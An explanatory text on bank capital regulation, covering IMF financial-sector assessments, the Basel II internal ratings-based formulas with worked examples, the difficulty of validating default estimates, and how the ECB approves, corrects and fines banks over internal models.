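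In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) examined why the IMF had failed to give clear warnings before the 2008 financial crisis. It blamed groupthink, staff reluctance to challenge the authorities of the largest economies, and a belief that sophisticated markets and large banks could regulate themselves. Making assessments compulsory ensures that they take place, but it does not make the assessors more sceptical.

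The IMF can judge that a supervisor follows good practice without predicting that no bank will fail, and its reports on Ireland and Iceland did include warnings. But the reports also gave reassurance that the banks could survive a shock, and this soon proved wrong.

The IMF has changed the programme several times since. Changes in 2009 made the IMF and the World Bank separately accountable for their parts and allowed shorter assessments of particular topics. The compulsory assessments followed in 2010, and from 2013 the IMF paid more attention to how trouble could spread across borders when choosing countries. The IEO's 2019 evaluation found that financial surveillance had improved substantially since the crisis but its quality was uneven. It also found that the fixed five-year cycle for 29 jurisdictions left too few resources for other countries, and recommended allocating assessments more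 by risk.

The 2021 reform only partly adopted that aim. It introduced the ten-year cycle for less important financial sectors but also added 18 jurisdictions to the compulsory list. The IMF scheduled another review for 2026 to examine how well it had carried out the 2021 priorities, according to the *ONBC Annual Report 2025* of the Nordic-Baltic Constituency, a group of countries that share a seat on the Board.

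### Do better grades go with safer banks?

If the principles describe good supervision, banks should be safer in countries with better grades. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2010), in *Basel Core Principles and Bank Risk*, tested this on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured each bank's safety by its Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets.

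Suppose a bank earns an average of 1% a year on its assets, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and has capital equal to 5% of its assets. Its Z-score is (1 + 5) ÷ 1.5, or 4. Its return would have to fall four standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital, so a higher score means a safer bank.

They found no robust relationship between Z-scores and a country's overall compliance with the principles, or its compliance with any group of them. Nor did compliance predict a Z-score calculated for the banking system as a whole.

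*Banking on the Principles* (Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008), an earlier study that used Moody's financial strength ratings for banks, was slightly more encouraging. Ratings were higher in countries that complied better with the principles on providing information, but compliance with the other principles had no robust effect. Better information may make banks safer by exposing their risks to supervisors and investors. A rating agency may also simply give higher ratings to banks it has more information about.

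These studies may have missed real benefits of supervision. Z-scores depend on past returns, so a bank can look safe during a boom while it makes loans that later ruin it. The grades are also imprecise. Seal and O'Doherty warn that assessments inevitably depend on the country and the time, and that the Swiss grades of 2025 are not directly comparable with earlier ones. If two assessors would grade the same supervisor differently, a comparison of 86 countries could miss a real effect.

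Seal and O'Doherty also cite more recent research suggesting that banks are typically less fragile in countries that better meet Principles 1 and 2, on powers and independence. That fits what happened in Switzerland, but countries with strong, independent supervisors also tend to have better courts and governments, which may partly explain the difference. The evidence is too weak to treat a good overall grade as a sign that a country's banks are safe. The detailed findings, such as FINMA's inability to enforce an order during an appeal, are more useful because they identify specific things that can go wrong.

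### What a country can refuse

A country on the compulsory list must take part, but the IMF has little power to punish one that does not. It publishes the names of members whose consultations or compulsory assessments are more than 18 months late. A country that takes part can still withhold three things.

The IMF presumes that its main FSAP report will be published, but the government can refuse consent. The IMF records that Canada consented to publication of its latest assessment. The recommendations left with the authorities at the end of the visit are confidential whether or not the report is published.

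A member country can withhold data on individual banks, because the IMF's founding treaty does not oblige it to provide information detailed enough to disclose the affairs of particular companies. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, let the assessors read its files on banks' models, but another supervisor could refuse. For stress tests, the authorities can run the calculations themselves and give the IMF only the results, so the IMF then depends on the authorities it is assessing.

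A country can reject the advice. In 2021 IMF directors said that members had implemented most FSAP recommendations, and that difficulties came from domestic politics or technical disagreements. They welcomed including the authorities' own views in the reports. The FSB also follows up FSAP advice in reviews of its members. Mondaq's legal commentary *IMF Publishes 2025 Financial System Stability Assessment for Canada* argued that the IMF's proposal to give Canada's bank supervisor more independence from politicians was not feasible in a parliamentary democracy.

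Supervisors often have reason to welcome the criticism, because it can help them get powers and staff from their governments. After the IMF's visit, the Swiss government proposed letting FINMA intervene earlier and impose fines. Those changes need parliament's approval and will take years to implement.

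## Credit-risk models under Basel II (2004 to 2008)

The 1996 rules let banks use their own models only for market risk. Loans kept the fixed risk weights set in 1988, although at most banks the loan book is much larger than the trading book and errors in measuring its risk are more dangerous. In June 2004 the Basel Committee extended modelling to loans in a new accord, Basel II. Under its internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank enters its own default estimates into a formula that the Committee set.

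### Why the Committee did not copy the 1996 rules

By the late 1990s many large banks used models of their whole loan portfolio to set prices and limits. An article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Using Credit Risk Models for Regulatory Capital*, called the market-risk rules a "useful prototype" for a similar system for loans. The Basel Committee was more doubtful. Its task force surveyed 20 large banks in 10 countries, and *Credit Risk Modelling* (1999) reported that none had a formal programme for backtesting its estimates of unusually large loan losses. Most loans have no daily market price, defaults are rare, and the models relied on assumptions with little evidence behind them. In one of the few independent tests, Nickell, Perraudin and Varotto (1998) ran two types of model on large portfolios of international bonds over ten years. Losses exceeded the models' figures several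 times as often as they should have.

Keeping the 1988 weights was not attractive either, because banks had learned to exploit them. Hall's *Basel II* names this arbitrage as one reason for the revision. The Committee published a first proposal in June 1999 and a detailed one for loans, *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach*, in January 2001. The IRB approach was a compromise in which banks would supply estimates about their borrowers, but the Committee would set the assumption about how defaults cluster in a bad year, the part of the banks' models with the least data behind it.

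### The bank's three estimates

A bank using the IRB approach sorts its borrowers into grades and works with three quantities:

- Probability of default (PD) is the average share of borrowers in a grade that default within a year.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the exposure that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, after it has sold any collateral.
- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower is likely to owe at that point. If a company has drawn 60 million of a 100 million credit line, and the bank expects it to draw half of the rest before defaulting, the EAD is 80 million.

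Multiplying the three together gives the expected loss. For loans to companies, banks and governments, the approach has two versions. In the foundation version the bank estimates only the PD, while in the advanced version it estimates all three. Loans to households have only one version, in which the bank estimates all three. The Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, the part of the accord on minimum capital, divides the work for company loans as follows.

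| Input | Foundation | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Bank, but at least 0.03% | Bank, but at least 0.03% |
| LGD | Rules: 45% for ordinary unsecured loans, 75% for subordinated ones | Bank |
| EAD | Rules | Bank |
| Maturity | Usually 2.5 years | Bank calculates it |
| Formula, correlation and confidence level | Rules | Rules |

Later reforms tightened these limits, and the current BIS text sets the minimum PD at 0.05% and bars the advanced version for some borrowers.

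### The corporate formula

The capital requirement K, as a share of the exposure, is

K = LGD × (bad-year default rate − PD) × maturity adjustment.

The bad-year default rate is the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse:

bad-year default rate = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)].

N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and G is its inverse. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) derives the expression from another idea of Robert Merton's, that a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. If changes in asset value follow a normal distribution, a company with a PD of 1% defaults if its assets fall by 2.33 standard deviations or more, which is G(0.01) without its minus sign. Part of any change comes from the general economy and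 part from the company's own circumstances. R, the asset correlation, measures how strongly the economy affects asset values. G(0.999), or 3.09, represents a one-in-a-thousand bad year. In such a year the economy causes much of the fall needed for default, so a smaller loss from the company's own problems is enough to cause the rest.

The formula then subtracts the PD because banks should cover expected losses through loan prices and provisions. A bank whose provisions fall short of its expected losses must deduct the difference from its capital. The maturity adjustment raises the requirement for longer loans, which have more time to deteriorate. It equals

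[1 + (M − 2.5) × b] ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

and M is the maturity in years. Finally, RWA = 12.5 × K × EAD.

The Committee set R at close to 24% for the safest companies, falling towards 12% for the riskiest:

R = 0.24 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD)), to a very close approximation.

These values came from default records that G10 supervisors had collected. For household loans, the Committee set the values by working backwards, partly from the capital figures that large banks' own models produced, so even the fixed part of the system depended partly on those models.

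The capital required for a loan depends only on that loan, not on the bank's other loans. This made the system simple enough for many banks and supervisors to use. But the formula requires no more capital from a bank that lends only to property developers than from one with equally rated borrowers in fifty industries. The Committee left supervisors to judge such concentrations.

### What a lower estimate is worth

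The table shows the calculation for a loan of 100 million to a large company, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. It uses PDs of 1% and 0.5%.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Bad-year default rate | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Minus PD | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Times LGD | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity adjustment | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | 92.3% | 69.6% |
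| Capital at 8% of RWA | 7.39 million | 5.57 million |

The 1988 Accord required 8 million of capital for the loan, whatever the borrower's condition. Under the IRB approach, moving the borrower from a 1% grade to a 0.5% grade lowers the requirement by 1.82 million, or about a quarter, and by 182 million on 10 billion of such loans. The expected loss that the bank has to cover also halves, from 450,000 to 225,000 per loan. In a grade of 200 companies, the difference between a 1% and a 0.5% default rate is one default a year.

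A bank using the advanced version can also lower its capital requirement by lowering its LGD estimate. K is proportional to LGD, so cutting the estimate by a fifth, from 45% to 36%, cuts required capital by a fifth.

The Committee wanted banks to benefit from adopting the more advanced methods, but it also wanted to keep total capital in the system roughly unchanged. It therefore planned to multiply IRB risk-weighted assets by a factor, provisionally 1.06. This raises both figures in the table by 6% and does not change the proportional reward for a lower estimate.

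### Why default estimates are hard to check

Each year, a supervisor can compare about 250 forecasts from a trading model with results, but only one from a model that estimates defaults over a year. The 1999 survey report had already concluded that a test like the one for market risk would need "an impractical number of years of data". At a 99.9% confidence level, a bank's loan losses should exceed an accurate model's estimate once in a thousand years on average, so no bank will observe enough of these exceptions to test its model.

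The Committee fixed the formula, so supervisors did not have to run that impossible test. They only had to check averages such as the probability of default (PD), though even an average is hard to check for good borrowers.

Suppose a bank lends to 500 well-rated companies and estimates their PD at 0.1%, when the true rate is 0.2%. With the same LGD and maturity as above, the error lowers the risk weight from 44% to 30%. Over 20 years, the bank's estimate implies 10 defaults and the true rate implies 20. If defaults are independent, a supervisor who rejected the estimate at 16 or more defaults over that period would wrongly reject about 5% of accurate estimates and accept about 16% of those that were half the true rate. It therefore takes around 20 years of data to tell the two apart with tolerable reliability.

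Basel II required five years of data, though national supervisors could accept two at the start. Over five years, a supervisor would expect 2.5 defaults if the bank's estimate is right and 5 if the true default rate is twice as high. Flagging an estimate at six or more defaults keeps false alarms below 5%, but it misses 62% of the understated estimates.

Correlation between borrowers makes testing harder still, because a recession can bring several defaults at once and a boom can bring none for years. At the correlation the formula assumes for such borrowers, about 23%, a test with the same error rates as the 20-year one would take about 36 years, even if the bank had an unlimited number of borrowers. Adding borrowers helps only up to a point, because each year provides only one observation of the economy.

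Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, asked what a bank can infer when nobody has defaulted. Their answer was to use the highest PD that remains compatible with the record. For 700 borrowers and one clean year, they solve

(1 − PD)^700 = 5%,

which gives 0.43%. At any higher PD, a year without defaults would have had less than a 5% chance. That calculation assumes independence. With a correlation of 12%, the bound rises to 1.45%, because one good year for the economy could explain the clean record. Five clean years bring it down to 0.18%. Grigutis (2023), in *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, describes the method as widely used. It puts the cost of missing data on the bank, but someone still has to choose the confidence level. At 50% rather than 95%, the bound for one clean year with correlation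 is 0.17%, so the choice matters more than most of the evidence.

The Basel Committee's *Update on work of the Accord Implementation Group* (2005) called checking IRB systems one of the accord's greatest challenges. After banks raised concerns about portfolios with few defaults, the Committee issued guidance in September 2005. The current version, in the Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026), accepts that backtesting may not provide strong evidence for such portfolios but does not exclude them from the IRB approach. Banks can pool data, merge similar grades, use an upper bound like Pluto and Tasche's, or compare their ratings with those of rating agencies and with bond prices.

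Pooling data adds information about actual defaults. Comparing a bank's estimates with those of rating agencies or markets is a weaker check, because they can make the same mistake as the bank. The Committee had already raised this objection in 1999.

It also relied on the "use test", which requires a bank to use its credit-risk model in its own risk management, extending the 1996 condition to loans. But a bank may use different figures for capital than for other purposes, such as pricing, if it can justify the differences, and a supervisor then has to judge the justification.

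### Operational-risk models

Basel II also introduced a capital requirement for operational risk, which Better Regulation's *Operational Risk* defines as the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events. Fraud, lawsuits and computer failures all count. The simpler methods used a bank's gross income as a stand-in for its risk. The advanced measurement approach let a bank use an internal model instead, as Lubbe and Snyman explain in *The advanced measurement approach for banks*.

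Many banks estimated how often losses occur and how large they are, then combined the two into a distribution of total annual losses. The model had to draw on four kinds of information: the bank's own losses, losses at other firms, imagined scenarios, and the state of the bank's business and controls. US rules required at least five years of internal data, but the FDIC (2024), the US deposit insurer, warns in its guidance that such a period may contain few extreme losses. Extreme losses determine the capital figure, so banks had to rely on scenarios, which are much easier to adjust than a record of defaults. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* reports the first international attempt to collect data on all four elements, four years after the Committee approved the approach.

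### The academic critique of 2001

Seven academics and practitioners objected to much of this before the rules were final, in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001). They welcomed the aim of tying capital to risk but argued that the proposals could make the financial system less stable.

They mainly argued that risk models treat markets like the weather, which forecasts do not affect. In a crisis, banks with similar models and rules sell the same assets at the same time, and their selling causes the losses they are trying to avoid. They cited October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days as investors rushed to exit the same trade. This argument applies most directly to trading books, because banks cannot sell most loans quickly.

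For lending, their point about the business cycle matters more. Estimated default rates fall in a boom and rise in a recession, and capital requirements fall and rise with them. In the example above, if the estimated PD rises from 0.5% to 1%, the bank needs a third more capital for the same loan. It may have to find that capital, or cut its lending, during a recession, when a cut would hurt the economy most. Danielsson (2003) repeated the warning that rules based on measured risk could increase instability.

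They also argued that banks lacked the data to model operational risk, and that supervisors, especially in poorer countries, could not match the banks' specialists. A supervisor might also use its discretion to favor its own country's banks.

The final rules met some of these objections. Banks had to base the PD on average conditions and not just the current year, which dampens the swings, and the LGD on a downturn. They also had to run stress tests. The Basel Committee said it set the confidence level as high as 99.9% partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates. For the first three years, a temporary floor kept capital from falling far below the 1988 requirement. But a bank could still gain by lowering its estimates, and none of these measures dealt with banks reacting alike in a crisis. The Committee also kept the operational-risk models.

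The advanced versions became available at the end of 2007, after the credit crisis had begun. Wood's *Basel II backlash*, in *Risk* magazine, reported that critics were now attacking the accord's foundations for the first time. It quoted Charles Goodhart of the London School of Economics, one of the seven who had already attacked those foundations in 2001.

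## How a supervisor approves, corrects and withdraws a model

A supervisor cannot wait twenty years to find out whether a default estimate is right, so it mostly checks how the bank produced the estimate. The European Central Bank (ECB) does this in the euro area, where it has directly supervised the largest banks since November 2014 and shares the work with national authorities. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) does it under rules that started from the same EU law.

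### From application to permission

Suppose a euro-area bank has credit RWA of €100 billion, including €10 billion for loans to mid-sized companies, and wants to use a new model for those loans. A bank that has never used the IRB approach must first have run a similar rating system in its own risk management for at least three years. The application then goes through four stages:

1. Staff who did not build the model validate it. The EU's main law on bank capital, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), requires the bank to validate the model before it receives permission and to check that the model suits the loans it will cover.
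2. The bank discusses its plans with the supervisor, then files an application with the model's documentation, the test results and the expected effect on capital.
3. An inspection team visits the bank, requests standard sets of data, interviews staff and drafts a report. Experts from other authorities compare the draft with reports on other banks, so that similar faults lead to similar findings, and the bank comments on it.
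4. The ECB's Supervisory Board approves a draft decision and its Governing Council adopts it. If the group has subsidiaries outside the euro area, their supervisors may take part. The bank can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

The law requires the ECB to grant permission to a bank that meets the conditions, so the ECB can refuse only because of a specific failing. Its guide to internal models, which is more than 300 pages long, explains how it interprets the conditions (ECB, 2026). The ECB revised the guide in July 2025 to cover machine learning (ECB, 2025). Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB revises guide to internal models* (2025) adds that the revision clarified senior managers' responsibility for making sure an application is ready. The June 2026 update changed little, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and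 EGMA)*. It removed the guidance on estimating how much of a credit line a borrower will draw, because new EU guidelines are coming, but kept the criteria for machine learning, which require a bank to be able to explain the model, justify its complexity and show that the data are good enough.

The PRA follows a similar process but also expects a named senior manager to confirm in writing each year that the bank's models comply. A bank can wait a long time for approval. In September 2023 Metro Bank told investors that the PRA wanted more work on the bank's mortgage model and would not approve it that year. The bank's shares fell by about a quarter, and within a month it had to arrange new capital.

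EU and UK rules also contain a use test, which requires the model's ratings and loss estimates to play an essential part in the bank's lending decisions, risk management and internal allocation of capital. Inspectors can check, for example, whether loan officers' limits depend on the rating and how often staff override it. The test is better at exposing a model that ranks borrowers badly than one whose estimates are all too low. If every probability of default (PD) is half what it should be, the ranking stays the same, and the bank can keep using it to choose borrowers while its capital requirement is too low. Loan pricing might not expose the error, because the bank may use different PDs to set prices.

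### Which changes need approval

Banks change their models constantly, and supervisors cannot inspect every change. EU rules sort changes to credit-risk models into three classes:

- For a material change, the bank needs permission first.
- For a less important change, the bank gives two months' notice, and the supervisor can object or reclassify the change as material.
- For a minor change, the bank notifies the supervisor afterwards.

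A change is material if it cuts the RWA of the loans that the model covers by at least 15%, or the group's total credit RWA by at least 1.5%. Increases do not count towards these thresholds, which makes sense because banks gain from lower figures. If the new model in the example reduces the RWA on company loans from €10 billion to €8.3 billion, it crosses both thresholds, because it cuts the RWA on those loans by 17% and the group's total credit RWA by 1.7%. Market-risk models have a similar division between permission and notification, as *Final report draft RTS on model extensions and changes* (2024) explains. The report is by the European Banking Authority (EBA), the agency that drafts the EU's detailed banking rules.

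The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) shortens the list of changes to credit-risk models that count as material whatever their effect on risk-weighted assets. Replacing a simple regression with a neural network would still need permission, but a bank that dropped years of data would only have to notify its supervisor, unless the change crossed a threshold. The EBA argues that the volume of applications has strained supervisors, delayed improvements to models and left too little time for investigations that supervisors choose themselves. It also notes that the latest Basel rules put floors under modelled capital. In June 2026 the EBA listed the new standard as awaiting the European Commission's approval.

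The draft requires a bank to add up related changes to one model, so it cannot split a large cut into small ones. But if one change affects several models, the bank applies the thresholds to each model separately. Suppose the bank has five models with RWA of €10 billion each, and a single change in method cuts each by 10%. Each cut is 1% of the group's RWA, so none crosses a threshold, yet the group's RWA falls by €5 billion and its minimum capital by €400 million. The supervisor would have two months to object. The draft also leaves banks to define some of the measures, including how far a change must alter the ranking of borrowers before it counts as fundamental.

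The ECB has made approval faster too. Under a reform that the ECB (2026) announced in March, banks have been able to use a materially changed credit-risk model soon after filing a complete application since 1 October. Until the ECB has inspected the model, the risk weights cannot fall below 98% of their previous level. In the example, the bank could lower its RWA on company loans from €10 billion to €9.8 billion at once, which saves €16 million of capital at the 8% minimum. It would save the remaining €120 million only after an inspection. If a bank extends a model to new loans, the floor is 100% of the current risk weights. The ECB can still insist on an inspection first in sensitive cases.

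The floor is a sensible answer to the delay problem because it lets a bank replace a bad model quickly while removing most of the benefit of a model that understates risk. But it applies only to changes that need approval. A bank can cut a model's RWA by 14% without needing approval or being subject to the floor, whereas if the change cuts RWA by 16%, the bank can count only a 2% reduction until the inspection. The weakest part of the reform is that it relies on the bank's own control staff to confirm credibly that the new model complies, even though the ECB had found widespread faults in that function five years earlier.

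### The Targeted Review, 2016 to 2021

When the ECB became a supervisor, it inherited hundreds of models that national authorities had approved under different readings of the law. *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes how the ECB re-examined them. The review began in January 2016 and covered 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the total assets of banks under direct ECB supervision. Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations between the second quarter of 2017 and the end of 2019. They looked at nearly all the market-risk models but only the largest and most doubtful credit-risk models, which covered 66% of the relevant exposures.

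They made more than 5,800 findings and rated about 30% of them high severity. Such findings were common in every type of model.

| Type of model | Investigations | Investigations with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and small firms | 85 | 67% on PD; 95% on LGD, where reviewed |
| Loans to larger companies and banks, with few defaults | 76 | 96% on PD and LGD |
| Market risk | 31 | About 60% on the VaR method |
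| Default by trading partners | 8 | 60% on validation and governance |

One simple fault was in how several banks averaged their default rates. The law requires an average of the yearly rates, but these banks divided all their defaults by the total number of borrowers over the period. In the ECB's illustration, a bank grows from 500 borrowers with 25 defaults in the first year (5%) to 2,400 borrowers with 55 defaults in the seventh (2.3%). The average of the seven yearly rates is 3.1%, but the banks' method gives 2.7%. It understates the PD by 11.5% because it gives more weight to the later years, when the bank is larger and defaults are rarer.

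The choice of period can matter even more. In another illustration, the average default rate is 1.6% for 2005 to 2017 but 0.8% for 2013 to 2017. A bank that uses only the data from 2013 to 2017 meets the five-year minimum but leaves out the financial crisis. The law also requires the data to represent the likely range of default rates, so the bank would have to justify the choice or change it. An inspector can find both faults by reading the bank's calculations, without waiting for more borrowers to default.

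The ECB followed the inspections with 253 decisions, some of which it was still preparing when it published the results in April 2021. It estimated that the decisions would raise RWA by about €275 billion, or 12% of the RWA covered by the inspected models. Under the 8% minimum capital requirement, that increase would require €22 billion of capital. The ratio of common equity to RWA would fall by 0.51 percentage points at the median bank and by 0.71 on average.

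This is strong evidence that permission alone had not kept models within the rules, but weaker evidence that banks had deliberately understated their risks. The ECB said that some findings came from differing national interpretations or unclear guidance. The 12% also comes mainly from restrictions that the ECB imposed where a model might understate risk, and these can only raise RWA. But the figure leaves out the effect of improvements that banks made before the inspectors arrived, and of applications they withdrew because they realised the new model would not pass.

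The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models if they made the required corrections. It now says the review and the EBA's reforms have substantially improved the models and the staff who check them, and cites this as a reason for the faster approvals of 2026. The ECB is judging its own programme here, though its assessment may be right.

### Conditions, limits and add-ons

The mildest response to a faulty model is a recommendation, which has no legal force. An obligation is a binding order to fix a fault by a deadline, and the bank can keep using the model in the meantime. The order can require the bank to document a choice, to justify or change it, or simply to change it. In the Targeted Review, banks had 12 to 18 months to meet more than 40% of obligations, and longer to meet about a third.

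Because repairs take so long, the ECB imposes what it calls a limitation if a model may be underestimating the capital a bank needs. A limitation takes effect at once and lasts until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has fixed the fault. It can stop the bank from using the model for some loans, add a margin to an estimate, or put a floor under an estimate or the resulting RWA. About three-quarters of the decisions in the Targeted Review contained at least one limitation. For example, where inspectors did not trust a bank's LGD estimates for company loans, the ECB could set a floor at the values in the foundation approach, at that time 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan. In a few cases it did not trust the PDs either, and set the floor at the level given by the standardised approach. For market-risk models, supervisors can also raise the multiplier for faults that the count of exceptions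 does not reveal.

An add-on can be large relative to the whole group's risk-weighted assets (RWA). SEB, a Swedish bank, told investors that its RWA would rise temporarily by about 5% while it reworked the models of its Baltic subsidiaries.

Banks have broken each of these kinds of order, and the ECB has fined them for it:

- **A deadline.** Belfius, a Belgian bank, asked in June 2021 to replace outdated credit-risk models, as Finadium's *ECB fines Belgian bank €6.9mn for internal models breach* recounts. The ECB agreed and required it to put the new models into use by 26 January 2024. The bank missed the deadline by nearly 14 months and was also late with an audit report on the models. The fine, set out in the ECB's *Imposition of an administrative penalty on Belfius Banque SA* (2025), was €6.94 million.
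- **A limit on use.** BofA Securities Europe used its market-risk model for options on government bonds between 2022 and 2024, although it knew that its permission did not cover them. The ECB (2026) fined it €6.2 million in March.
- **A floor.** Crédit Mutuel, a French group, did not apply floors that the ECB had set for certain loans between May 2021 and April 2022. The ECB (2024) called this serious negligence and imposed two penalties totalling €3.54 million.
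- **A margin for error.** SEB's three Baltic banks took 26 months to set up an adequate method for adding a safety margin to their estimates. The ECB (2025) fined them €1.24 million in April.

A bank can also break the terms of its permission by not using its model. Banque Internationale à Luxembourg intentionally did not apply its approved models to loans already in default, and so avoided deducting a shortfall in its provisions from its capital. It overstated its capital for three quarters, and the ECB (2026) fined it €3.255 million in June.

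### Fines and withdrawal

In the most troubling of these cases, BNP Paribas Fortis, another Belgian bank, understated its RWA for 31 consecutive quarters from 2014 to 2021, using models it knew were severely deficient. It told the ECB only when it had new models ready for approval, seven years after it had identified the problem, according to Belga News Agency's *Bank BNP Paribas Fortis has to pay European fine of 10m euros*. The ECB fined the bank €10.4 million, according to Finadium's *ECB fines BNPP Fortis €10.4mn for reporting miscalculated RWA*.

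A fine of that size seems unlikely to deter a bank. Spread over 31 quarters, it is about €1.3 million a year. If capital costs a bank 6 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, €1.3 million is the extra cost of about €22 million of capital, which is the minimum required for about €280 million of RWA. On these assumptions, a bank that hid more than €280 million of RWA for that long would save more than it paid in fines. The bank also pays years later, and only if the supervisor finds out. Fines for errors outside internal models are similar in size. In February 2026, Markets Media's *ECB Fines J.P. Morgan for Misreporting Capital Requirements* (2026) reported a €12.18 million penalty, partly for putting company loans in the wrong risk-weight category for 15 quarters.

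A floor or an add-on probably deters banks better than a fine, because it directly removes the capital saving and lasts until the bank repairs the model.

The final step is to stop using the model. A bank can ask to return to a simpler method, and some did so during the Targeted Review. The ECB now encourages banks to return to the standardised approach where portfolios are small, data are poor, or models cost too much to maintain.

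A supervisor can also revoke permission against the bank's will, but it rarely does. In the best-known case, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority withdrew National Australia Bank's permission to use its market-risk model in March 2004, after traders hid losses on currency options that reached A$360 million. The bank had to use the standard method and aim for a total capital ratio of 10%, up from 9%.

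The ECB regards a capital floor at the standardised level as less severe than revocation. The bank must hold at least as much capital as it would without the model, but it can choose whether to repair the model or give it up. Supervisors seldom need to revoke approval, largely because a floor removes the whole benefit of a model, leaves the bank a reason to fix it, and avoids a public conflict with a bank that may already be in trouble.

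### Too few inspectors, and the bank's own data

Model specialists are scarce, and banks can usually pay them more than supervisors can. The ECB admits that even before the Targeted Review it had too few people to handle banks' requests for approval. It completed the review by borrowing staff from other inspections and using consultants. Consultancies also work for banks, so the ECB required them to keep their teams separate and barred the people involved from related work for a period afterwards.

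The shortage also affects which models the ECB inspects. Banks' own requests triggered more than 90% of the 74 on-site model investigations it conducted in 2025, so a bank that left a bad model alone was much less likely to receive a visit than one that tried to improve it. The 2026 reform is meant to free inspectors to examine models whose results differ from those of other banks, which would correct this imbalance if the ECB uses the time that way.

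Inspectors also rely on the bank's records. They can test the data for errors and compare banks, but they may not learn what the bank's staff have already discovered. BNP Paribas Fortis knew about its faults throughout the Targeted Review. A duty to report known defects at once would have helped only if the bank had feared the consequences of staying silent more than those of reporting them.

Supervisors are also slow to escalate. According to Finadium's *ECB fines SEB Baltics €1.2mn for internal models breach*, SEB's Baltic banks missed clear requirements even after receiving extra time. SEB says the effect on its capital had been in place since 2023, which shows the value of a capital add-on that takes effect before any fine. Belfius was still using its outdated models in March 2025, almost four years after it had asked to replace them. The ECB's own approval process took up part of that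 time.

### Capture and the retreat of US supervision

A supervisor who works with the same bank for years may start to see problems as the bank does, or may hope to work there one day. Economists call this regulatory capture. One remedy is to move staff between banks. In a June 2026 letter, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, repeated its concern that the FDIC, which supervises many US banks, did not require case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*). Rotation has a particular drawback for models, because a new examiner may need months to understand a complex one. In some investigations, the ECB sent a team leader and some inspectors from another country, while the bank's regular supervisors supplied background.

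Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, sees a deeper problem, which is that nobody has defined what supervisors should achieve. His paper *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* starts from the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank. None of them failed because of an internal capital model, but the agencies that supervised them also supervise models. Nearly everyone blamed the supervisors, whose shortcomings had lasted several years under both Republican and Democratic appointees.

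Tarullo argues that such failures are likely to recur even when an agency's leaders want strict supervision. No one can directly measure a bank's risk of failure, so agency leaders struggle to judge how well their examiners work, and Congress struggles to judge the leaders. Agencies respond by standardising procedures. This makes examiners easier to monitor but discourages them from using their judgement, which is the reason for having supervisors as well as rules. He acknowledges that three case studies are not enough to condemn the whole system. He thinks AI tools may eventually be the best remedy, partly because banks already use AI to manage their risks.

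The Targeted Review partly answers his argument about procedures. Common checklists and comparisons between reports helped the ECB find thousands of faults that national supervisors had missed or tolerated. But most of these were breaches of written requirements, which standard procedures are better suited to finding than new risks that no rule covers.

US supervisors now have fewer resources and less freedom to criticise banks. Tarullo cites the Federal Reserve's 2025 plan to cut its supervisory staff by 30%. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed to limit formal criticism mainly to breaches of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands* reports that the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, defended the resulting rule in October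 2026, arguing that it would focus supervision and not weaken it.

The defence has some merit, because examiners who fill their reports with complaints about paperwork can distract a bank, and themselves, from the risks that could destroy it. Tarullo also accepts that standardised supervision can burden banks with unnecessary demands. But for models, a test of material harm delays objections, because poor documentation, weak validation and a badly chosen data period cause no loss in a good year. The ECB's inspectors found most faults in areas like these. A US examiner can still object to a fault that breaks a specific capital rule. Otherwise, the examiner has to show that the fault could do material harm, and the bank usually holds the evidence for that.

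## Home and host supervisors decide together, from 2003

A large banking group often uses one credit-risk model in several countries. Its head office builds the model and pools the data, but each foreign subsidiary is a separate bank with its own depositors and capital requirement. The home supervisor, in the head office's country, is responsible for the whole group, while the host supervisors, in the subsidiaries' countries, are responsible for the local banks.

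Home and host supervisors can reasonably disagree about the same model. If the model misjudges one country's loans, the error may hardly matter to the group, yet it could cause the subsidiary that made those loans to fail. But if every host insisted on its own approval, a group in ten countries would face ten inspections and might have to run ten versions of the model. The 1996 market-risk rules had already required approvals in more than one country, and Basel II extended the problem to ordinary lending.

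### Six principles and no referee

The Basel Committee's *High-level principles for the cross-border implementation of the New Accord* (2003) kept the existing division of labour. If the home and host supervisors took different approaches, the home supervisor made the final decision, but only on the group's consolidated figures. A subsidiary still had to comply with the law of its host country.

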